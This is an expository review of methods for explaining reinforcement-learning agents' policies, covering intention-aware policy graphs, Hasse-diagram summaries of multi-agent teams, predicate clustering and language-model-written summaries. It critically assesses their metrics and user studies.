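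The 91 per cent is an average of the graph's own predictions, not an observed success rate, and by construction it can't be below 50 per cent. If the graph's transitions are inaccurate, the reliability score will be too. The results for the agent in the table above suggest that this matters. Its surrogates ranged from earning nothing to matching the original, yet the researchers found little difference between the four graphs in coverage and reliability. A direct test would record new episodes and count how often the agent fulfils the desire after the intention reaches $C$. The papers plot individual runs in this way but give no overall count.

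They used such a plot to look for gaps in the explanation. In one run, the agent had no intention above the threshold between about steps 200 and 280. Both pots were full of soup, and the partner kept sending onions instead of a dish. Near the end, the agent stood at the service counter with soup, facing an onion that someone had left there, and kept interacting with it. The graph had no node for this situation because it had never come up in the recordings.

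### From kitchens to recorded drives

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos et al., 2025) applies the method to 830 real driving scenes from the nuScenes dataset, each about 20 seconds long. Eleven predicates describe the car's speed, steering and lane position, its progress along the road, its next turn, and whether there are stop signs, crosswalks, traffic lights, pedestrians, cyclists or other objects ahead. Their values can be combined in 122,880 ways, but the scenes contain only about 33,000 frames.

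With $C=0.5$, the graph attributed some intention to the car 75.7 per cent of the time, with a reliability of 92.0 per cent. Most of this coverage comes from lane keeping, which the car fulfils by going straight, accelerating or braking while aligned with its lane. That includes nearly everything a car does on an ordinary road, so we learn little about the car's purposes from the high coverage. The more interesting intentions were rare. For example, the graph attributed the intention of letting a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk 1.0 per cent of the time, with a reliability of 83.6 per cent.

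In one scene, another vehicle cut in and the car braked almost to a halt. The program's explanation was that braking furthered a change to the left lane, because it had a 20 per cent chance of raising that intention by 0.008. Montese and colleagues think the car was avoiding a collision, which wasn't on their list of desires. The program can only choose reasons from that list, and because it counts increases that are merely possible, it may give a negligible reason instead of reporting that it found none. Requiring a minimum increase would have prevented this explanation.

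The graphs were more useful for finding faults in the data. The car's intention to change lanes appeared later than it should have, and Montese and colleagues traced the delay to a lane divider missing from the map. At night, the car never showed an intention to stop at a stop sign or to ignore one, which may mean the night scenes contain no labelled stop signs.

### When different states share every value

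Two states that call for different actions can have the same predicate values, like the two cars at rest near the flag in Mountain Car. CAPS may be able to separate such states by action or value, but a graph built from predicates can't, even with more recorded episodes.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented agent at a traffic light that is red 50 per cent of the time, yellow 45 per cent and green 5 per cent. Going up earns a reward on green and a penalty on red. The agent always goes up on green and left on yellow. On red, it picks at random among left, right and down.

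If the only predicate is "the light is red", yellow and green share a node labelled "not red". The label is true of both, but it hides the agent's strict rule of going left on yellow and up on green. The graph shows the agent going left 90 per cent of the time and up 10 per cent, apparently at random, and only going up is rewarded. The predicate "the light is green" gives a better graph because it merges red and yellow, where the agent's choice hardly matters as long as it doesn't go up.

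The "red" graph is worse than the "green" one, but it scores better on average uncertainty about the action, where lower is better. With natural logarithms, the uncertainty is 0.71 for "red" and about 0.85 for "green" (the paper gives 0.89). A fidelity score would rank them correctly, at 62 per cent for "red" and 67 per cent for "green", but the whole difference comes from the 5 per cent of steps with a green light.

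The driving study had the same problem with real traffic lights. The nuScenes map doesn't record their colour, so cars approaching red and green lights can be in the same abstract state. Montese and colleagues assumed that every light was red and suggest that green lights explain most of the cases in which the car didn't brake. Stop signs may cause similar confusion because the predicates don't record what the car did earlier. A car that has stopped properly and is pulling away can look the same as one that is rolling past the sign. In the graph, the car was classed as ignoring a stop sign 3.2 per cent of the time, more often than it was classed as approaching one.

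### Summarising a team with a shared policy

With several agents, the combinations multiply again, since each agent has its own value for every predicate. In 2022, Boggess and colleagues gave three rescue robots six predicates each, such as "has detected the victim". That makes 18 yes-or-no values and 262,144 possible joint states. The trained team visited only 63 of these states, with 577 transitions between them. This was still too much to read, so the researchers summarised it in a small chart.

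The program finds the most probable path from the start to the completion of all tasks. It gives each transition a length of $-\log P$, so that the shortest path has the highest product of probabilities, and finds that path with Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. It then keeps only the moments when the robots complete a task. In the example, a path of eight states becomes three columns: the drone and a ground robot rescue the victim, two ground robots remove an obstacle, and the drone puts out a fire.

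The most probable path may not show the most probable order of tasks. Suppose one path in which the victim comes first has a probability of 10 per cent, and twenty paths in which the fire comes first have 4 per cent each. The chart would put the victim first, although the fire comes first in 80 per cent of runs. Adding up the probabilities of paths that share an order would fix this.

To answer questions such as "when does the drone rescue the victim?", the researchers adapted Hayes and Shah's method and added a filter. Without the filter, the answer was that the drone does so when it detects the victim and a certain ground robot either doesn't detect the fire or doesn't detect the obstacle. Fires and obstacles are irrelevant to this task, and the answer omits the drone's need for a ground robot's help. The filter keeps only the relevant robots and predicates, which also makes the minimisation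 faster. For 19 warehouse robots, the filtered method took about four seconds, while the unfiltered one hadn't finished after an hour. However, the user must specify in advance which robots have to cooperate on which task, so the answer partly repeats what the user already knew.

In a study, 116 people answered on average 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 with an animation of the same path. With filtered answers to queries, they got 5.2 of 6 questions right, compared with 2.3 with unfiltered answers. The significance tests seem to treat every answer as an independent observation, although each person gave several. This exaggerates the certainty, but differences this large would probably remain significant under a stricter test.

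### Teams without a shared clock

The 2022 method assumes that someone can observe the whole team's state at each moment. In a decentralised team, each agent follows its own policy and sees only its surroundings, and the agents may not share a clock. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) therefore summarises only what the separate records establish about the order of tasks. It uses a *Hasse diagram*, a graph in which an arrow from one task to another means that the first came before the second. If no path connects two tasks, their order is unknown.

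The algorithm takes one episode and reads each agent's list of completed tasks in turn. It creates a node for each new task, adds the agent's name if the task already has a node, and draws an arrow from the agent's previous task. Suppose three robots have these records:

- Robot 1 did A, then C.
- Robot 2 did B, then C, then D.
- Robot 3 did A, then D.

Robot 1 gives the chain start → A → C. Robot 2 adds the chain start → B → C → D, and C now carries both robots' names, which shows that they did it together. Robot 3 adds an arrow from A to D. The last step removes any arrow that a longer path makes redundant, including this one, because A → C → D already puts A before D. In the finished diagram, A and B both come before C, and C comes before D. The order of A and B is unknown because no robot did both.

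Boggess and colleagues prove that no path in the diagram contradicts any agent's record and that each agent's full record lies along some path. The proof covers a single episode, and the construction assumes that each task happens only once, since a repeated task would create a loop. An arrow shows only the order in which tasks happened, so Robot 1 may have done A before C by chance rather than because it had to.

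Other episodes may produce different diagrams, so the researchers suggest showing a representative one, such as the most frequent. In their largest search-and-rescue setting, with nine agents and seven tasks, 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, so none was the most frequent. They note that the number of arrows took only six different values across these diagrams, but two diagrams with the same number of arrows can describe quite different plans.

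### Answers with "may"

The same paper answers three types of question from a collection of diagrams, and it marks the conditions whose order is unknown.

To answer "when do agents 2 and 4 complete task C?", the program finds the node for task C in each diagram. Tasks with no path to or from this node go on a list of uncertain conditions. The program treats these as true when it converts the nodes to truth values, then minimises the formula as Hayes and Shah did. A template uses "must" for conditions that are certain and "may" for those that are uncertain. In the published example, agents 2 and 4 must both complete task C, task A must be complete, and task B may need to be. Only the conditions on A and B add anything to the question.

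To answer "why don't they complete C when only A is done?", the program compares that situation with the nodes in which the agents do complete C. It then lists what is missing. In this case, B may need to be complete.

To answer "what happens after C?", the program lists the tasks directly below C in each diagram as certain successors and the tasks with no known order as possible ones. But it combines the lists from all the episodes, so a task that followed C in only one episode out of 100 still counts as certain. In a food-gathering task with nine items, the answer named all eight other items as certain successors and none as possible.

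Marking conditions as uncertain is better than guessing, but an explanation can end up with only uncertain conditions. In the search-and-rescue setting, the "when" answers had 9 certain and 2 uncertain conditions, compared with 54 conditions for a baseline adapted from Hayes and Shah. In a warehouse with 19 tasks, the answers had 153 conditions, all uncertain. The baseline had 267, and neither list was usable.

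### The comparison with a CAPS baseline

No earlier method summarised decentralised teams, so Boggess and colleagues adapted CAPS. They used 100 episodes to build a separate graph of task sequences for each agent and displayed the graphs side by side. The table shows the largest setting in each environment.

| Task | Agents | Tasks | Nodes, Hasse diagram | Nodes, baseline | Arrows, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
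| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 534 | 525 |
| Food gathering | 9 | 9 | 10 | 723 | 714 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 1,274 | 1,270 |
| Pressure plates, which open doors for other agents | 7 | 6 | 7 | 265 | 258 |

Much of this large gap comes from how the researchers counted. The Hasse figure is the average size of a diagram for one episode. Each diagram has one starting node and one node per task, so its size doesn't depend on how complicated the team's behaviour is. The baseline figure covers everything that happened in 100 episodes. Drawing all 100 search-and-rescue diagrams would take 800 nodes, more than the baseline's 534. Conversely, a baseline for one episode would need nine starting nodes and one node for each task each agent completed, or 16 nodes if no two agents shared a task.

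The baseline is also large because its branches never rejoin. In every row, its nodes outnumber its arrows by exactly the number of agents. A connected graph with one more node than arrows is a tree, so each agent's graph must be a tree. An agent that does A, B and C ends at a different node from one that does B, A and C, although both have finished the same tasks. With seven tasks, such a tree can have up to 13,700 nodes, one for each possible sequence. Merging sequences that contain the same tasks would reduce the maximum to 128.

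CAPS merges similar states and lets the user choose a smaller graph. The adapted version apparently does neither, so these numbers are not evidence that CAPS itself produces unreadable graphs. CAPS was also not designed for teams.

The comparison does support the narrower criticism that separate graphs can't show cooperation. Readers can even infer a plan from them that never happens. Suppose robot 1 does A in 60 per cent of episodes, while robot 2 does X in 40 per cent and Y and Z in 30 per cent each. If robot 2 does X only when robot 1 does something other than A, then A and X are the robots' most likely choices but never occur together. The baseline highlighted each agent's most likely sequence, so its readers could easily have made this mistake. A graph of the joint states, as in the 2022 method, would have been a fairer baseline wherever a central record exists.

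### The two user studies

Twenty people compared the summaries. They answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new method and 3.1 with the baseline, a statistically significant difference. They rated the new summaries higher for completeness but not clearly higher on the other six scales, such as understanding and trust. The interface converted the Hasse diagrams into a table of who did what and a list of ordering rules, and it showed the three most frequent plans. The study therefore supports using a text version of the diagrams over side-by-side graphs, but it didn't test the diagrams themselves. For some questions, participants had to judge whether one task must *always* come before another, which a handful of recorded plans can suggest but not establish.

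Another 21 people tested the answers to queries. They did significantly better with the new method on all three types of question and rated it higher on all seven scales. But the test favoured answers that include uncertain information. In the published examples, one question has "maybe" as a choice, and another asks for every task that *could* come next. The baseline lists only conditions and tasks that are certain, so a participant who read it correctly could still get such questions wrong. The new answers do include what could happen, which is valuable to an operator who has to plan around a robot team. The study doesn't show whether their lists of "must" conditions were any better than the baseline's, because no reported score measures those lists separately.

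## Written summaries of trajectories, with and without language models, 2025 to 2026

When predicates define the states, a complete account of a policy has to cover every combination of predicate values that the agent visits, and there are often too many to read. Terra and colleagues shortened the account by clustering the combinations and ignoring the rare ones in each cluster. They proposed their method in January 2026 as a replacement for Hayes and Shah's, and it produces sentences instead of a graph. Other researchers dropped the list of predicates and had a language model write the summary from a transcript of the agent's behaviour.

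### Clustering the combinations

In Terra and colleagues' system, a user types a question such as "When will you do X?". A language model translates the question into a database query, which fetches the recorded states in which the agent did X. A separate program then writes the answer in four steps:

1. It converts each state to its predicate values.
2. It clusters these lists of values with k-means.
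3. In each cluster, it keeps the most common combinations of values until they cover a set share of the states, called the inclusion threshold.
4. It states only the predicates that have the same value in every combination it has kept.

A template joins the predicates from one cluster with "and", and the clusters with "or".

As an invented example, suppose a spacecraft is landing, and one cluster contains 100 states in which the agent fires the main engine:

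| Height | Descent | Tilt | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fast | Left | 60 |
| High | Slow | Left | 25 |
| Low | Slow | Left | 10 |
| Low | Slow | Right | 5 |

With an inclusion threshold of 0.8, the program has to cover at least 80 states. The top row covers 60 and the top two rows cover 85, so it keeps those two combinations. They agree on height and tilt but not on descent, so the description becomes "high up and tilted left". This is true of 85 states. In another cluster, the description could also fit a discarded combination, and would then be true of more states than the kept combinations cover.

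Raising the threshold to 0.9 adds the third row and leaves only "tilted left", which is true of 95 states. At 1.0 the program keeps all four rows, which have no predicate in common, so the description is empty.

Terra and colleagues' program applies its threshold to whole combinations of predicates, so the full description is true of at least that share of the cluster's states. CAPS applies its threshold to each predicate separately, and predicates that are each true of most states may rarely be true together. Suppose a cluster has five equally common combinations, and a different one of five predicates is false in each. Every predicate is then true of 80 per cent of the states. A separate threshold of 0.75 would keep all five predicates, although no state satisfies them all. Terra and colleagues' program, with its threshold at 0.8, would keep four of the combinations and state the one predicate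 on which they agree. This description gives little information, but it is true of 80 per cent of the states.

The guarantee is limited because the clusters contain only states in which the agent did X. The threshold controls how many of those states the description covers, but not how often the agent does X when the description is true. If the spacecraft is high up and tilted left in 1,000 other states, and the agent fires a side engine in all of them, the sentence about the main engine stays the same.

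### Turning the sentences back into actions

To score their descriptions, Terra and colleagues turned them into weighted rules, as they did for the 2017 method, and compared several ways of setting the weights. Weighting each condition by the share of an action's steps that satisfy it, which is close to what the inclusion threshold controls, gave an average fidelity of 60.3 per cent. Weighting by the share of the condition's steps in which the agent takes the action gave 68.3 per cent, and this is also the share a reader needs to predict the agent. Their sample answer, about tilting an antenna, prints a percentage after each condition, such as 19.31 per cent, but a reader cannot tell from the answer which share it is.

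The exact inclusion threshold made little difference. Average fidelity stayed between 64.6 and 67.4 per cent for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, then fell to 63.1 per cent when the program kept every combination. Terra and colleagues conclude that the rare combinations are most likely outliers. Some could equally be unusual situations that the agent handles differently, and these would hardly affect a fidelity score.

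A finer vocabulary helped more. Instead of just "high" and "low", a feature can have up to seven levels, such as "very low" or "medium". The table shows some results for Mountain Car. Recall is the share of an action's steps that the rules get right, averaged over the three actions. The last column gives the average length of ten episodes in which the rules controlled the car, where 200 steps means failure.

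| Levels | Conditions | Fidelity score | Recall | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.9 | 87.9% | 62.7% | 139 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 90.0% | 73.7% | 140 |
| 5 | 15.7 | 91.6% | 91.6% | 138 |
| 7 | 19.0 | 89.0% | 87.8% | 175 |

With two levels, the rules have good fidelity but poor recall. Rules that got two of the actions right 94 per cent of the time and always missed the third would have a recall of 62.7 per cent, so these rules probably almost never predicted the agent's rarest action. The fidelity score doesn't show this, but recall does and is easy to report alongside it.

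Fidelity again predicted reward poorly. The seven-level rules matched the agent slightly more often than the two-level rules but took 36 steps longer to reach the flag. In the antenna task, rules with 80.2 per cent fidelity earned a total reward of 10.10, while rules with 70.4 per cent earned 10.88, close to the agent's 11.08. Terra and colleagues concede that the rules can't replace the agent in CartPole or Lunar Lander, where a few wrong actions at critical moments ruin the run. In CartPole, the rules averaged 17 per cent of the highest reward.

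All these scores are probably somewhat too high. Terra and colleagues used the same recordings to write the descriptions and to score them, and the ten test episodes used the same random seeds as the first ten recorded episodes, so the car started from the same positions. Some states also fit no condition, including 17 per cent of those in Lunar Lander with two levels. The program assigns such a state to the nearest condition by numerical distance, which someone reading the sentences can't do.

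They also tuned the predicates with a procedure that moves each cut-off up or down and keeps the change if the rules match the agent better. This raised fidelity in Mountain Car from 91.6 to 93.7 per cent, but moving a cut-off changes what the predicate's label means. In their example, an expert counts a radio signal's quality as high above 13 decibels, while a cut-off of 10 might separate the agent's actions better. An engineer who reads "high" in the tuned description will wrongly exclude signals between 10 and 13 decibels. Nobody tested whether people understood the descriptions, and some are hard to read, since a single condition for the antennas can list five features.

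Terra and colleagues tried writing the text with three language models of different sizes. The models left out some information and presented the rest imperfectly, so the researchers went back to a template.

### SySLLM

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, had a language model both find the patterns and describe them. Their main tests used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which an agent sees only part of its surroundings. To turn the recordings into text for the model, a hand-written program called the captioner lists the objects in view and their positions relative to the agent, and converts each action into a phrase such as "move forward".

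The researchers recorded 50 episodes per agent and put the captions and the reward so far into a prompt for GPT-4 Turbo. The prompt also described the task and listed topics to cover, including navigation, efficiency, randomness and the agent's field of vision.

The model wrote ten summaries, and a second model turned each into a vector. A program then averaged the vectors and chose the summary whose vector was fifth closest to the average. Admoni and colleagues took one from the middle because they had noticed that summaries near the average tended to be general and those further away more specific. This method compares the summaries with each other but not with the recordings, so it cannot filter out a mistake that appears in all ten.

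The conference version, *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), adds two agents in Crafter. When a Crafter recording is too long for one prompt, the model summarises parts of it and then summarises those summaries.

Free text can describe patterns that unfold over many steps, which a predicate on a single state can't. One agent in a door-unlocking task could see only a 3×3 square, and its summary described it as following the right-hand wall. Another summary described a random agent as opening and closing doors repeatedly and dropping keys it had just picked up. Such descriptions could help someone debug an agent.

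The one summary that Admoni and colleagues print in full also contains errors. The summary, which describes an agent trained to unlock the door quickly, gives the number of episodes as 70, but the researchers recorded 50. In the prompt, 70 is the maximum number of steps in an episode, so the model probably confused the two. The model also inferred that the agent can't see far and recommended widening its field of vision, although this agent could see every square in front of it. The prompt may have suggested this answer, because it instructed the model to work out the agent's field of vision and warned that it might not cover the whole grid.

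### How experts judged the summaries

To count unsupported statements, Admoni and colleagues recruited graduate students with experience of training agents. Three experts judged each agent. They watched about two minutes of video and wrote their own summaries, following nearly the same instructions as the language model. The researchers then split all the summaries into single claims and calculated two scores:

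- Recall is the share of an expert's claims that also appear in the model's summary.
- Precision is the share of the model's claims that the expert accepts. Experts judged any claim they hadn't made themselves as matched, partly matched or not matched.

A partial match counts as half a match in both recall and precision, each of which averaged 0.84 over eight agents. Four of the agents had at least one average below 0.8, although the paper describes the scores as consistently above that. The lowest average was a recall of 0.69, for the agent whose summary contains the errors above.

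A precision of 0.84 means that the experts withheld about a sixth of the possible credit. All the experts rejected one claim, that an agent frequently checks for walls. But experts who have seen two minutes of video can't verify a claim about the average over 50 episodes, and may accept it because it sounds right. They also didn't judge any summaries written from the task description alone, which would have shown how many claims a language model can get right without seeing the agent. For example, one summary includes the claim that an agent opens the red door before the blue one, which the task requires.

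The model evidently used the recordings, since it recognised that the random agents had no coherent strategy, which a description of the task wouldn't suggest. Admoni and colleagues also cite performance figures to support claims, but the figures are often irrelevant to them. For example, they pair the statement that an agent turns towards the nearest key or door with its 93 per cent success rate, but an agent could succeed just as often by searching the room in a fixed order.

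### Text against video

In a larger study, 192 people compared the summaries with highlight videos made by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. This method selects important states using the same difference in $Q$ estimates that CAPS uses for DQN agents, then shows the moments around them while avoiding similar clips.

Participants watched an agent for two minutes, then rated a written summary and a highlight video of it. The text scored higher on all eight scales, and 75.5 per cent preferred it. Some said they learned from the text why the agent behaved as it did, but had to interpret the video themselves. However, the language model that wrote the text was given only captions and rewards, so the reasons in the text were also interpretations.

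A second task tested understanding more directly. Participants received either a text or a video summary and had to pick the agent it described from three short clips. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. For the short-sighted agent, people with the text were significantly more confident. The preference for text is clear, but this task gave no evidence that it helped people recognise an agent better than video did.

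### When the agent does something unexpected

A language model asked to explain an agent's behaviour may instead describe how people usually approach the task. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* tested this with hand-written agents whose strategies were known. In a simulated search and rescue, one agent cleared rubble as soon as it found any, and another explored every room first. GPT-4 explained single actions that fitted both strategies, and an expert checked 20 explanations in each case.

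Given samples of an agent's states and actions, GPT-4 named the strategy correctly 60 per cent of the time for the agent that cleared rubble immediately, but never for the agent that explored first, apparently because it assumed that a rescuer would start rescuing at once. The researchers then trained a decision tree to imitate each agent and gave GPT-4 the conditions under which the tree chose the action, which raised accuracy to 90 per cent for both agents. For an agent that ignored victims and rubble and followed a fixed route, accuracy was 5 per cent with the samples and 80 per cent with the tree.

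SySLLM uses far more data and describes whole policies, so its error rate may be lower. The result is still worrying for tasks like Mountain Car, where the obvious guess is wrong.

Readers may not notice such mistakes. In a study with 29 participants, people predicted the agent's next action better when the explanation was based on the tree, but they didn't significantly prefer it to one based on samples. Some said in interviews that they liked an explanation even though it didn't fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of another agent. The statements that participants marked as false were also not significantly related to the ones that were false. The 75.5 per cent preference for SySLLM is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy.

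### Finding an error in a sentence

Terra and colleagues' method and SySLLM ask for different work from the person who sets them up:

| | Terra and colleagues | SySLLM |
|---|---|---|
| A person supplies | Predicates, or just words for levels that a program chooses | A captioner, a description of the task and a list of topics |
| The summary can describe | Which feature values go with which action | Anything the model infers from the captions, including patterns over time |
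| To find an error | Count the states that contradict the sentence | Turn the sentence into a test, or ask someone who has watched the agent |

SySLLM still requires someone to choose a vocabulary, but for the captioner instead of the predicates. If the captions leave out an object's colour, the language model can't detect that the agent reacts to colour. Admoni and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with complex images would need a vision model to write the captions, which could make mistakes of its own.

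A program can check "high up and tilted left" on every recorded state. To check that an agent turns towards the nearest key, someone must first decide how close to the key's direction the agent must turn, and how soon after the key comes into view. They can then count how often this happens and compare the result with an agent that turns at random. The resulting test is itself a predicate, but it covers several steps instead of one. The claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls" can't be tested even this way, because MiniGrid has no action for checking.

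Another test of a sentence is whether it helps someone make a prediction. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a language model as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest. Other language models summarised the games and proposed 14 hypotheses about how the first model's play changed during training. Three developers of the game environment rated these alongside 40 hypotheses derived from a language model's internal features. The 14 from the summaries got the highest ratings for being worth exploring and for being easy to apply to new examples.

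The summary hypotheses did much worse when a language model had to use them. The model saw two excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and had to put them in order, with and without a hypothesis. Only 3 of the 14 summary hypotheses improved its accuracy significantly, compared with 26 of 29 hypotheses based on groups of related internal features. When people did the same task, 1 of the 6 summary hypotheses tested helped them. The excerpts were 250 tokens long, roughly 200 words, and Yan and colleagues suggest that this put hypotheses about long-term strategy at a disadvantage. For example, a true hypothesis about how alliances develop over a whole game could fail this test.
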